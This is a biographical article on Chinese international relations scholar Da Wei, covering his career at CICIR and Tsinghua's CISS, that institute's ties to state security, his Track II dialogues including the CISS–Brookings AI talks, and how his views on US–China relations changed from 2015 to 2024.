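# Da Wei: career and writing on US–China relations

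## How did Da Wei become a specialist on the United States?

Da Wei (达巍) is a Chinese scholar of international relations who specialises in the United States, particularly its foreign and security policy and its relations with China. He directs the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing and teaches in the university's Department of International Relations. According to his official CISS biography, *DA Wei*, he had previously worked for more than two decades, until 2017, at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large government think tank in Beijing, where his last job was running the institute of American studies.

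Officials in Beijing read Da because he writes for them. In *DA Wei*, a 2024 episode of The Trialogue, a podcast about relations among the United States, Russia and China, he said that his centre's papers on that year's US election and the war in Ukraine had drawn responses from senior leaders and the foreign ministry. When NPR, the US public radio network, interviewed him in 2025 for the second time in two years, it remarked that American specialists have found him a useful person to talk to, even though China limits what people may say on sensitive subjects.

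In February 2026, Da Wei flew to New York for a Track II dialogue, an unofficial meeting of experts and former officials who have no authority to negotiate. The delegation list in CISS's notice of the meeting (2026) consists largely of retired senior figures, including a former deputy governor of China's central bank and a former deputy head of the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Of those who made the trip, he was the only one listed with a university post. In November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, the Chinese business news service Yicai Global asked him what would follow (*China-US Ties Prove More Resilient Than Expected, Tsinghua Scholar Says*).

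### From Chinese literature to American studies

He did not start out in American studies, or in politics at all. He grew up in an "urban island" within rural China during the country's reform era, in the words of CISS's *DA Wei* (2024), a summary of an interview about his life and teaching. His first degree, from the University of International Relations (UIR) in Beijing, was in Chinese literature. He stayed at UIR for a master's in international relations and then took a doctorate in the same subject at CICIR, according to ThinkInChina's *DA Wei*, a biography from his years at the think tank. CICIR could award the doctorate because a state committee had authorised it to run graduate courses, as the Open Source Center's *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011) explains. (The Open Source Center was a US government office that analysed foreign media.)

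The move from UIR to CICIR was common. The Open Source Center found that nearly half of CICIR's senior leaders in 2011 had studied or taught at UIR.

No public biography says when he joined CICIR. He left in September 2017 after more than twenty years, according to a biography from Peking University, so he must have joined by 1997. The American political scientist David Shambaugh wrote in *China's International Relations Think Tanks* (2002) that the institute's influence began to decline in the mid-1990s. He attributed this to the loss of senior analysts whom CICIR could not adequately replace and to the Foreign Ministry's growing dominance. Some of the best younger analysts had also left.

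Da Wei's interests seem at first to have ranged beyond American policy. He has written or edited books including *Who is Chinese* and *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (negative liberty is freedom from interference).

Before the directorship, Da Wei represented CICIR in Washington and headed its president's office. ThinkInChina's biography gives no dates for either post. It appears to list his jobs from latest to earliest, so the Washington post probably came first.

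The dates of his visiting posts are more certain. He was a visiting senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, from 2006 to 2007, and a visiting associate at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), also in Washington, from 2008 to 2009. Peking University lists him at SAIS from 2006 to 2009 and omits the Atlantic Council, but CISS, ThinkInChina and Bush China Foundation's *Da Wei* all describe two separate stays, which is the safer account. The second stay was around the time Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush as president.

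He became director of CICIR's Institute of American Studies in 2013, a post that Yuan Peng, then a better-known America specialist, had held in 2011. Da Wei has said that the institute worked on US politics, foreign policy, military and security policy, and the economy, as well as China–US relations. While director, he spoke at an event after the 2016 election on what China expected of President-elect Donald Trump, according to *Da Wei*, his speaker page at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institution. He left in September 2017 and became assistant president of UIR.

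### Inside CICIR

Da Wei called CICIR a think tank "in the government and funded by government". In 2024, he recalled that it had about 200 researchers and perhaps another 200 staff in his time, but cautioned that he had left seven years earlier and that much might have changed. Earlier outside counts were similar. Shambaugh put the total above 400 around 2001, and the Open Source Center put it at 380 a decade later.

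Researchers at CICIR spent a lot of their time on policy papers, which are short internal analyses for senior leaders that usually stay unpublished. They also wrote for academic journals and commented in the media, and CICIR often held meetings with foreign counterparts, many of them American. Da Wei believes he can work in a university today because of his journal articles.

When the podcast's host, Peter Slezkine, asked how China's many government-affiliated institutes divide the labour among themselves, Da Wei replied that they compete. He said that several do similar work, any of them can write for the government, and success depends on a paper's quality and timing. CICIR may have more influence on one topic, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the country's main state academy for those fields, on another.

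Shambaugh's older study helps explain why the system has so much duplication. Each main ministry involved in foreign affairs had its own think tank, and analysis went up through that ministry with little formal exchange between ministries. Two institutes could easily work on the same question at the same time without seeing each other's work. Analysts met at conferences, often abroad, but the contact was personal.

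The United States was CICIR's main subject. By the Open Source Center's count, it was the topic of 53 per cent of the articles on foreign affairs in the institute's Chinese-language journal between June 2009 and December 2010, and of 60 per cent in the English-language one. CICIR has long specialised in the United States. It became an institute in 1965 and was apparently the only one in its field to keep working, at least in part, through the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76. According to Shambaugh, its staff seem to have helped China's leaders during that decade to interpret Richard Nixon's change of policy towards China and to prepare for the visits of Henry Kissinger and Nixon. The authorities did not designate CICIR an "open" unit, free to deal with foreigners, until 1980, which its own website gives as the year of its foundation.

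In 2013, Da Wei took over American studies, the institute's largest subject. Other institutes were also sending papers on the United States to the same readers.

### What researchers have documented about CICIR, UIR and state security

Da Wei uses the word "government" when describing CICIR but does not name a ministry. Scholars and foreign governments link it to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, which was founded in 1983 and combines counter-espionage at home with intelligence work abroad.

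The most detailed evidence is in *Redesigning state security*, a peer-reviewed study of the ministry's structure by Joske and Jeon (2025). They conclude that CICIR is the public name of the ministry's Research Bureau, which was the 11th Bureau until a reorganisation in 2018. Their evidence includes a 1994 bibliography in which Xinhua, the state news agency, attributes one of CICIR's journals to the 11th Bureau, and a 2013 photograph of a CICIR vice president speaking in front of a screen that identifies him as deputy chief of "a ministry's research bureau". They have not established the bureau's current number.

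Chinese media seldom mention CICIR's connection to the Ministry of State Security, but the Open Source Center found that in 2009 a Xinhua magazine described CICIR as "subordinate" to the ministry. The Center also noted that Geng Huichang, who became minister of state security in 2007, had been CICIR's president from 1990 to 1993. It found no other senior ministry official who had worked at CICIR, and no senior CICIR figure who had worked at the ministry. In *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (2025), the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens calls CICIR a think tank affiliated with the ministry and notes that it houses the country's flagship research institute on Xi Jinping's concept of state security.

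Shambaugh's account is harder to reconcile with this. He writes that CICIR was under the ministry from the early 1980s until 1999, when the leadership moved it back under the party's Central Committee. Yet he also lists the ministry as one of CICIR's two superior bodies after 1999, says that the ministry paid most of the bills, and names the party's top foreign policy group as the principal customer. Joske and Jeon's photograph is from fourteen years after the transfer. Most likely, CICIR served the party leadership while it remained part of the ministry.

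The sources conflict more openly about UIR. The Chinese government says the university operates under the Ministry of Education, according to an old encyclopedia entry, *University of International Relations*. Shambaugh writes that Premier Zhou Enlai ordered its creation in 1964 to train intelligence personnel, some of whom would work under cover at Xinhua. In January 2024 the Canadian government put UIR on a list of institutions that it considers a high risk because of direct or indirect connections with military, defence or state security bodies. The list, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024), does not explain individual entries. CICIR is not on it, but this is little evidence that CICIR lacks such connections, because the list exists to screen grants for research in sensitive technologies and CICIR studies international politics. *BIETA*,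 a report by the security company Recorded Future, goes further than Canada and says that the Ministry of State Security runs UIR.

CICIR's researchers published under their own names and met foreigners openly, and the institute's place in the bureaucracy does not show what any one of them did. Likewise, the findings about UIR do not show what any one student or staff member did. None of these findings adds anything about Da Wei's own duties to what he and his biographies state.

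### Policy papers and the problem of influence

Da Wei has written hundreds of policy papers for the Chinese government and dozens of academic articles, according to the Bush China Foundation and his department at Tsinghua University. So most of his work, by number of pieces, is not public. Peking University also lists more than ten ministerial-level research projects.

He has described such papers, though his examples come from Tsinghua, not CICIR. A paper on the war in Ukraine began with an analysis of what the war meant for China and the international order, and whether the effects were good or bad. His centre then suggested that China do more to help end the war and, in the meantime, contribute on humanitarian aid, food security and nuclear safety. For the 2024 US election, the centre worked through scenarios, including what China should do if Trump won and imposed the 60 per cent tariff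 he had talked about, and what would happen if Kamala Harris won.

Slezkine asked whether any of these papers had affected policy. Da Wei could not say, and he did not know which policies his own centre's work had shaped either. He explained that authors in the Chinese system find out what happened to a paper only through feedback. A response from a senior leader or a ministry suggests that somebody read the paper carefully, and a favourable response suggests that the reader found it interesting and useful. Sometimes an invitation to further discussion follows. The author cannot tell from any of this whether the paper changed a decision.

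A match between a paper and a later policy would not prove that the paper influenced the policy either. If several institutes submit similar advice, any or none of them may have influenced the decision. Policy can also shape the analysis. Shambaugh describes periods, notably the 1980s, when analysts had to justify policies that the government had already adopted on practical grounds. And a director with good personal connections can get a paper around the normal channels, so its reach may depend as much on the director as on the argument.

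Attempts to rank the institutes run into the same difficulty. A Chinese forum in 2006 placed CICIR sixth in the country for influence, reportedly based on the number of policy consultations, the number of reports submitted, and a judgement of how influential the advice had been. The first two measure activity, and the third requires already knowing how much influence an institute had. Shambaugh thought in 2002 that CICIR had lost ground, while *Original Source*, a description of CICIR's journal by the Washington think tank CSIS, credits CICIR with significant influence on how leaders think about foreign policy. Both could be right, since the assessments are two decades apart, but no public evidence would let a reader check.

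Some of Da Wei's work is closed to the public, though the kind of work differs between the two halves of his career. CICIR sent its work to officials through internal and classified channels, and such papers become known only by accident. Lee (2020) recounts in *China's think tanks* that in May 2020, after Da Wei had left, a newspaper reported on an internal CICIR paper warning that hostility after the coronavirus outbreak could tip relations with the United States into confrontation. At Tsinghua, he says, his centre does no classified research and he chooses his own topics, but the policy papers still go to officials and not to the public.

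Outside readers have access to Da Wei's interviews and journal articles, including two articles on US–China relations from 2015 and 2017. The articles may be a better guide to the closed debate than they might appear. Shambaugh found that the think tanks' journals had been printing criticisms of the United States for a year before the same criticisms appeared in China's defence white paper of 2000, in terms that surprised many foreign analysts.

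## How did he come to direct CISS, and how does his work fit with Fu Ying's?

Da Wei left CICIR in 2017 and returned to UIR, where he had studied as an undergraduate. He spent the next three years there as assistant president and dean of the department of international politics, according to his speaker's biography at the Delphi Forum, an annual conference in Greece.

His connection with CISS began before he joined Tsinghua's staff. In June 2020 ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, listed him as a dean at UIR and an adjunct senior fellow at CISS, which was then less than two years old. No public biography gives a start date for the fellowship. He has worked at Tsinghua since January 2021, according to his CISS biography. An undated Bush China Foundation biography lists him as a Tsinghua professor and a senior research fellow at CISS, which were probably his positions in his first months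 there.

By early May 2021 he was a deputy director. In that role he took a CISS team to visit companies in Datong, Shanxi province, and talked with local party officials about how international changes were affecting the city's economy, CISS reported. He was still a deputy director on 17 November, when he joined a webinar hosted by an Indian research institute on the danger of a US–China military conflict, according to CISS's *Da Wei at the Institute of Chinese Studies Webinar* (2021). On 14 December, when he moderated a seminar on the Biden administration's Summit for Democracy, CISS called him director.

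So he took over between mid-November and mid-December 2021, less than a year after arriving. The exact date is not public. On Think Tanks, a directory of policy institutes, lists Fu Ying as the centre's leader in 2021 and Da Wei in 2023, but lists no leader for 2022.

### Fu Ying's plan for the centre

Fu Ying was a career diplomat. According to the author note in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, she had been ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, a vice minister of foreign affairs, and chair of the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Tsinghua then made her honorary dean of its Institute of International Relations. She proposed a new think tank there, CISS, which opened on 7 November 2018.

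In her founding statement, which CISS publishes on its website, Fu wrote that China had caught up with other countries in the number of its think tanks but not in their quality. She thought a good foreign affairs think tank had to be "thirst-quenching", meaning that its research should be specific enough to meet policy needs. It also had to speak to foreigners, who heard too little about China and too much that was misleading, and to put itself in the position of decision-makers. She did not want the centre to be an ivory tower, and she said openly that it should serve the Communist Party as well as the country.

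She concluded from this that CISS had two missions. One was to study international affairs and advise on policy, and the other was to explain China's ideas and policies abroad through exchanges. She listed artificial intelligence among its main research interests, along with the global order, international security governance and national security.

The first mission was familiar work for anyone from CICIR. The second owed more to Fu's years as an ambassador, and she returned to it in *中英关系和未来展望*, an article on relations with Britain. Fu (2022) mostly blamed the United States and its allies for the friction between China and the West, but she also admitted that China lacked sophistication in explaining what it wanted and why. As one effort to explain China better, CISS has surveyed Chinese opinion on international security every year since 2023. It presents the survey to foreign readers as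 a "filter-free" picture of the country.

### Who is the director now?

The English title CISS uses for Fu has changed several times. She was "chair" in notices from 2020 and 2021. In March 2022, a few months after Da Wei took over, she was 创始主任 (founding director) on the centre's Chinese page. Recent English biographies usually use "Founding Chair". 主任 can mean either director or chair, so "founding director" and "Founding Chair" are probably two translations of the same title.

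In October 2026 Fu Ying led the Chinese delegation to the Arctic Circle Assembly in Iceland, and CISS described her in English as the centre's "Director", without "founding". This is most likely a translation error. The CISS staff list gives Da Wei as director, with Chen Qi, Liu Feng and Xiao Qian as deputies. Fu is not on the list, which includes the members of the academic and management committees. CISS also called Da Wei director in notices from May and July 2026.

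Da Wei runs the centre, and Fu Ying, its founder, still represents it at large international meetings. How much say she has in its decisions is not public.

### How the work compares with CICIR

Da Wei told The Trialogue that he wears "two hats" at Tsinghua, as a professor and as head of a research institute. Teaching takes up a good deal of his time. He said the institute's work is "quite similar to what I did in CICIR". The institute is small, with 17 people in research posts on its staff list, including four doctoral fellows and two non-resident fellows, compared with about 200 at CICIR.

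None of his research is classified now, and he can pick his own subjects, because the centre is outside the government and nobody gives it contracts or guidance. But nobody has asked for the papers either, and if he is fortunate, one reaches a senior leader's desk.

This freedom is narrower than it may sound to a Western academic. Da Wei was talking about the choice of topics, and Fu had already settled whom the research was for in her founding statement. The head of the centre's management committee is a deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Communist Party committee. Officials also take part in some of the centre's discussions. For a September 2021 seminar on AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, CISS invited experts from two Foreign Ministry departments and scholars from the armed forces' academies. A researcher who meets such people regularly will know what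 they are worried about, with or without a contract. Any foreign ministry would have wanted analysis of the two subjects Da Wei gave as examples of his centre's papers, the war in Ukraine and the 2024 American election.

CISS has also found outside backers for particular projects. The China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF) supported the centre's international forum, which he hosted in Beijing in March 2025 for more than 60 guests from China, the United States, Russia and other countries, according to CUSEF's *Events and News*. Two foundations outside China, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the centre's best-known project.

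### The dialogue with Brookings on artificial intelligence

That project is a Track II dialogue on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It began in October 2019, when Fu headed CISS and Da Wei was still at UIR. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that the two sides had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

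The participants began with weapons, hoping to learn how each side decides on the use of AI in national security systems and whether they could agree on limits. By early 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they agreed that weapons using AI should comply with international law, in particular the principles of distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (not causing excessive harm to civilians). They also agreed that such weapons should be under appropriate human oversight or control, and that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

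The two teams kept finding that the same English word could mean different things to each of them, so they started a glossary. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, among them "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". Each team set out how its own government's agencies defined the term, and then they compared the two definitions without trying to write a common one. A year later, also in Munich, they put forward 20 terms about AI risk and exchanged definitions for nine. The work was slow but useful, because two governments can both endorse "human control" and mean different things by it.

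The talks later moved from weapons towards the dangers of AI systems themselves. More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round on 11 and 12 February 2026, which CISS (2026) says dealt with "loss of control", the ranking of AI risks by severity, and misuse by non-state actors such as terrorist groups. They also discussed nuclear and biological security. "Loss of control" needed attention because, according to a CISS paper from the previous month, Chinese writing on AI had no settled definition of the phrase and generally treated it as whatever was left after defining control. Members of the centre's AI programme had further talks with Brookings in New York that September.

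The dialogue may have influenced the two governments, most plausibly on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should always control these weapons, months after the Track II teams had agreed on the same principle. The timing fits the idea that the experts helped prepare for the leaders' agreement, and Brookings has said that such preparation was part of the dialogue's purpose. But officials could easily have reached the principle on their own, and neither government has credited the dialogue with it.

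The American participants make fairly modest claims about the dialogue. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official, said that such talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". Officials seldom have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies, but they can use what they like from other people's. His colleague Ryan Hass recalled rounds that seemed to make no progress, followed by sudden improvement. Edelman attributed the dialogue's survival to mutual interest and said the two governments do not trust each other on these issues.

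### Who does what

Xiao Qian is the Chinese side's most visible representative in the AI dialogue. She has been a deputy director of CISS since at least September 2021 and is also vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. In June 2026 she presented the dialogue alongside Edelman at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Hass described her as Edelman's Chinese counterpart. She was one of seven people in the CISS delegation there, which did not include Da Wei or Fu (CISS, 2026).

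Da Wei was probably absent from the February round in Munich as well. CISS lists him in a delegation that was in New York from 8 to 12 February, and the Munich meeting was on 11 and 12 February. He also wrote none of the five essays in the June 2026 report on AI in China and the United States, which are by Xiao, Sun Chenghao, Lu Chuanying, Qi Haotian and Dong Ting. All five are members of the project team, though Qi works at Peking University.

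As director he is responsible for a centre that does a lot of work on AI, and he gave the opening remarks as host when it brought more than thirty experts from nine countries to a symposium on AI and security in October 2025 (CISS, 2025). There is no public evidence that he negotiated the glossary or shaped the shared positions on weapons. Two of those positions, on oversight of weapons and on nuclear decisions, are easy to attribute to him by mistake because he is listed first among the centre's staff.

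Fu has been more prominent on AI than Da Wei. She included AI in the centre's founding plan, and she led a group of Chinese scholars to the Paris AI summit in 2025, according to China-US Focus. Da Wei has mostly continued to study the United States, his subject at CICIR.

Fu and Da Wei have few joint appearances on public record and no known co-written articles. Even in 2021, when she was chair and he was her deputy, they led separate field trips. He led one to Datong in May, and she led one to Inner Mongolia in July to study the shift away from fossil fuels. They presumably met often inside the centre. As far as outsiders can see, the two missions she set for the centre connect their work, and he had long experience of the first.

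### Da Wei's own exchanges

He also spends much of his time on the second mission. He is vice chairman of the China Forum, the part of CISS that handles much of its international communication, and he has travelled widely since China reopened after the pandemic.

He led 15 Tsinghua students from Boston to Washington, evidently in the summer of 2023, on a trip called "Youth Voices". Their hosts in Washington included the US-China Education Trust (USCET), which arranged for them to hear Robert Sutter, a former US government analyst, speak frankly about Congress's suspicions of the Chinese Communist Party. The podcast China Hands has called the group one of the first Chinese student delegations to the United States, which must mean the first since the pandemic. The following August, he and a colleague, Liao Ying, took a second group, of 14 students (USCET 2024).

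Between the two trips, from January to March 2024, he was a China Policy Fellow at Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research centre, where he worked with Professor Jean Oi's China programme, according to APARC's *Wei Da*. He gave five lectures at Stanford and spoke at five other universities, including Harvard and the University of Denver. He also went to Iowa in January to watch the Republican caucuses, the first contest in that year's presidential race, according to CISS's *Da Wei Serves as Visiting Scholar at Stanford University* (2024).

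Da Wei later told The Trialogue that most of the people he met in Washington favoured the Democrats, and that he got a very different picture from Americans in other regions, such as the South. The Iowa trip makes sense, since a visitor who stays in the capital can easily misjudge the country.

At the end of his Stanford stay, Da and Sun Chenghao took two members of CISS Youth to Washington and New York. In six days they held more than 20 meetings with think tanks, businesses and government departments. They also visited the Chinese embassy, where the chargé d'affaires urged the younger members to devote themselves to China's diplomacy. CISS (2024) described the trip as both policy research and a chance to make young Chinese people heard, which fits both of Fu's missions.

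He can learn only so much this way. On a visit to Washington before the 2024 election, he did not try to meet anyone who worked directly for either candidate, because he thought it too sensitive while relations were poor. When he argues to American counterparts that Taiwan's leaders could drag the United States into a war, most of them say nothing. He suspects that they agree in theory but would find it hard to admit this to a Chinese visitor, though he told the podcast that he did not know. They may also stay silent out of politeness.

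He has made two trips to Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, one in 2023 and one in 2024. On the second, he lectured at a university summer school to students from Russia, China and elsewhere. He is not a Russia specialist, and he took the invitations as a sign that Russian institutions now want to hear from a wider range of Chinese scholars. Life in Moscow and St Petersburg looked normal to him, except that GPS did not work in Moscow because of Ukrainian drone attacks. He thought pro-Western views had faded among the intellectuals he met, even those who had studied in the West, but warned that a visitor's impressions can be superficial. In 2025 he was a visiting scholar at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

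His unofficial talks with Americans cover much of what governments argue about. In October 2025 he chaired a dialogue in Beijing with Evan Feigenbaum of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank. The participants discussed world trade rules, US–China economic policy, India's position between the two powers, and groupings such as BRICS. CISS (2025) counted it as the fourth exchange between the two institutions in three years.

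The New York meeting in February 2026, the third in a series, had more senior participants. Wu Ken, president of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, led the Chinese side, and the businessman Evan Greenberg led the American side for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Besides the retired economic and party officials, the Chinese delegation included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, and a former defence ministry official who had worked on military cooperation with other countries. CISS named the participants but did not report what they said.

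He was in New York again on 30 June for a much more public event, a forum that the Shanghai city government's information office ran with Bloomberg. He spoke with Bloomberg's chief economist, Tom Orlik, in front of more than 200 guests, according to CISS's *Da Wei Attends New York Forum of the Third Season of “Bund* (2026).

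## How did his view of US–China relations change between 2015 and 2024?

According to the summaries of his articles on China-US Focus, Da Wei described 2013 in January 2014 as a year of stability and growth in US–China relations and a model for the future, and argued that November that the agreements from a Xi–Obama meeting were not hollow. Ten years later, he told The Trialogue that relations already had many problems in 2014 and 2015. He was writing about those problems by August 2015, and the remedy he proposed then was far more ambitious than anything he was asking for in 2024.

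### The "grand consensus"

He set out the remedy in *Two Countries, One System* (2015), an essay published a month before Xi Jinping's first state visit to the United States. (He was still at CICIR then, though the byline now gives a post he took up in 2017.) He argued that relations since the late 1970s had rested on a "grand consensus" on the most basic questions: what kind of country each side wanted to be, how it would get there, what kind of country it wanted the other to be, and how it would treat the other.

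The United States wanted to bring China into the international system it led, and China wanted to join to modernise. But their ultimate aims differed. Americans hoped that China would adopt a market economy, move closer to Western democracy and support American leadership, while China's leaders meant to keep their own political system. The two countries could put off this disagreement as long as China was still joining. Da Wei thought this was why relations survived the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of a US surveillance plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Both governments were angry, but neither concluded that the other had changed its basic intentions.

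When China entered the World Trade Organization in 2001, it had more or less finished joining the international system. Americans then began to complain that engagement had not changed China's politics, while Chinese intellectuals increasingly saw the United States as an ordinary country and no longer as one to imitate. Over 35 years, China's economy had also grown from 12 per cent of the size of America's to nearly 60 per cent. Da Wei disagreed with the common view that trade was the "ballast" of the relationship. He thought that only a shared strategic idea could steady it, and that without one, a dispute about a reef or a computer network could easily make each side suspicious of everything the other did.

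He proposed a new consensus in which both countries would develop within the same international system. (The title reverses "one country, two systems", Beijing's formula for Hong Kong and Taiwan.) If China judged that it could keep rising inside the system, it should obey rules it had not written, use its rights under them to seek reforms, and accept that they would sometimes hurt its interests. The United States should accept that another country might peacefully overtake it, settle for less than absolute security, and stop assuming that its values suited everyone. He also wanted the two countries to reassure each other in practical ways. Washington could welcome China into the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade pact the United States was then negotiating, and Beijing could show that it did not intend to push the United States out of Asia.

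The proposal depended on an American government that wanted to keep leading the system and would give China more room in it. Donald Trump took office in January 2017 and withdrew the United States from the TPP within days.

### "America First"

In a 2017 article for a Peking University journal, Da Wei took up a question many observers were asking about Trump's foreign policy, which was whether the Republican establishment would tame the new president. He sorted Trump's decisions up to June into six groups, from campaign promises kept to positions that had become harsher than in the campaign, and concluded that the establishment had not tamed him. He found that where Trump had given way, he had mostly retreated for tactical reasons, changed his mind on a secondary issue, or lost to the courts and Congress.

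He thought "America First" combined two shifts. One was from liberalism to a rather crude realism, in which countries compete for fixed gains, strength matters most, and other countries' political systems are largely their own business. The other was from internationalism to nativism, in which the United States would save its power for problems at home, above all jobs and protection from terrorism.

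He expected China policy to follow from this. Barack Obama had fitted China into an Asia strategy, whereas Trump wanted results on particular problems, chiefly trade and North Korea. Trump also wanted "reciprocity", a word that American business and policy circles had used increasingly since 2015 to demand that China open its market as widely as America had opened its own. Da Wei asked why Americans were making this complaint now, and did not discuss whether it was fair. He thought they had tolerated terms they considered unequal while they saw China as a weaker country they could shape, but stopped as the gap narrowed and they lost hope of shaping it. He took this as a sign of declining American confidence.

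In the article, Da Wei described how Trump bargained. Trump would threaten to change a policy that suited China, such as the one-China policy (under which Washington has only unofficial relations with Taiwan), and then ask for something in return for leaving it alone. He had done the same with his threat to label China a currency manipulator. Da Wei pointed out that Trump had not yet made any substantial concessions in these deals. But he did not think the threats were all bluff, because many people in Washington wanted more pressure on China over trade and more support for Taiwan.

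He also saw a chance for the two governments to agree on some form of long-term strategic stability, because Trump, as an outsider, could ignore the establishment's habits, and his secretary of state was already talking about relations over the next fifty years. But Da Wei warned that Congress usually tries to offset any president's breakthrough with China, and that its efforts last longer because they are often written into law.

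### Taiwan after Pelosi's visit

In 2017, Da Wei said that a US–China trade war had not happened, but one began in 2018. By 2022, he was writing about the danger of military conflict. A translation of *How Can We Achieve New Stability on the Taiwan Issue* dates the original to 22 August 2022, less than three weeks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei.

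He blamed Pelosi for the crisis and called China's response restrained, although it included large live-fire exercises around Taiwan. Most of the essay explains why such crises had become more likely, whoever was to blame. Good relations had given each government a reason to hold back over Taiwan. When an earlier Speaker, Newt Gingrich, visited in 1997, China objected but let the matter pass because relations were improving. By 2022 the two governments had much less to protect. The balance of power had also changed. China was catching up with the United States and pulling away from Taiwan, so Americans would worry and help Taiwan arm even if Beijing did nothing.

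Da Wei thought talk of "red lines" was misleading because each side has a "red zone" with blurred edges. He compared the American one-China policy to a temple, writing that Washington had removed the statues one by one and still insisted that the temple was there. He thought Americans saw Beijing in a similar way. Beijing keeps repeating that it wants peaceful reunification, but its forces grow and operate more widely, so Americans conclude that it is giving up that policy.

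He did not think anyone could restore the status quo of ten years earlier. He thought the two governments needed a new understanding, like the one they worked out between 1972 and 1979, and would have to reach it through restraint and mutual assurances. Otherwise, they might have to wait for a bigger crisis, or a war, to settle their relationship. The essay's weakness is that he did not say what either side should stop doing.

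By 2024 Da Wei had lowered his expectations for cooperation between Washington and Beijing. Taiwan's new president, Lai Ching-te, had won with about 40 per cent of the vote, and Da Wei feared that Lai might provoke a crisis to rally supporters before the next election. In The Carter Center's *Da Wei on the U.S. Election and U.S.-China Relations*, he pointed to a precedent in 2004, under Chen Shui-bian, but Washington and Beijing were on better terms then and both worked to restrain Chen. He told The Trialogue that the two governments could no longer manage the problem together and that, at best, each could quietly discourage dangerous moves on its own.

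### Staying connected to the world

Early in 2023, Da Wei turned to what China should do if the United States would not cooperate. An abridged English version of his article on the subject came out on 1 February, and a fuller one, *Beyond the China-U.S. Wrestling Match*, on 14 February. He wrote the Chinese original before that month's quarrel over a Chinese balloon above the United States, according to *How China Should Engage with the US and the World* in Sinification, a newsletter that translates Chinese commentary.

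He argued that China should worry less about prevailing in each contest with the United States and more about its connections with other countries. In the long run, he reasoned, a country gets richer by raising productivity, through either a finer division of labour or better technology. Dividing labour more finely requires large markets, and improving technology requires foreign partners because no country can master every advanced technology alone. He wrote that American policymakers understood this and were building US-centred networks that excluded China, such as the AUKUS security pact and a group of chip-making economies.

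Da thought American policy was dangerous partly because it could provoke China into overreacting and making its own position worse. If China answered every American restriction with one of its own, it would cut the same ties that the United States was cutting. And if it treated too many things as security matters, it could "suffocate the economy, society and innovation".

Da Wei called his advice "addition and subtraction". He argued that China had no choice but to hit back on sovereignty and the political system. It should work out exactly what the Americans had blocked in trade, technology and culture, and look for ways around those restrictions. It should also build up ties with Europe, South-East Asia and developing countries, and with American states, companies and universities.

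He made this case in the party's own language, citing Xi on national rejuvenation and quoting Mao to show that "struggle" can include compromise. This probably helped the article spread. Sinification found that several Chinese think tanks and universities had reposted it, as had the nationalist newspaper Global Times. But Global Times' abridged version, *Thinking beyond US-China bilateral competition to win race with Washington* (2023), keeps only the point that countermeasures may speed up decoupling, and omits the warnings about overreaction and about treating too much as a security matter. The editors may simply have lacked space.

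### The "new normal"

He returned to the second warning in *Dynamics and Lessons of the “New Normal” in Sino-U.S. Relations*, written after Xi and Joe Biden met near San Francisco in November 2023. The translation dates the original to 1 December, which is probably a little late. Wong reported in November, in *‘New normal’ in US-China ties should avoid sweeping view of ‘security’ risks*, that the essay had appeared on a Tuesday that month, which would make it the 21st or the 28th.

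Da Wei thought relations might be settling into an uncomfortable coexistence, because both countries had come to accept four things:

- The relationship would be mainly negative for a long time.
- Neither side wanted a complete break, let alone a war.
- Neither could get everything it wanted. China could not stop the Netherlands from joining American restrictions on chips, and the United States could not make most countries choose sides.
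- Both economies had held up better than people feared.

In 2015 he thought lasting stability required the two countries to agree on their goals, but now he thought they might manage with a shared sense of what they could not achieve. He added that a sudden crisis or the 2024 election could end the stability.

Much of the essay is about China itself. On his visits to the United States that year, he noticed that few people outside Washington thought much about China, while the rivalry seemed to take up far more of Chinese society's attention. He put this down to American strength, since a richer country has resources to spare. He thought that China, as the weaker side, had to be especially careful about "securitisation", or treating an issue as a matter of security. He compared this to setting the flood-warning level on a river, where a mark set too high lets the town flood and one set too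 low wastes resources on floods that never come.

Da Wei did not name any Chinese policy that had set off the alarm too early, so it is hard to know how far he would have relaxed it. The one example he gave Wong was global supply chains, which he said countries should not treat as a security issue because bringing them home would be inefficient. Within a year he had partly changed his mind.

### Does China want America's place?

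In the essay, Da Wei also rejected the idea that China and the United States were fighting over first place. He wrote that China's aim was to keep developing, whatever happened to the gap between the two countries. China's income per head was still only about $12,000, and some 600 million people lived on around 1,000 yuan a month (roughly $140).

Rush Doshi, who according to ChinaTalk served on Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued the opposite in *The long game* (2021). He believes that China has long been trying to displace the United States as leader of the regional and then the global order. In his account, China has followed three strategies in turn, using military, political and economic means, and the first was to blunt American power in Asia.

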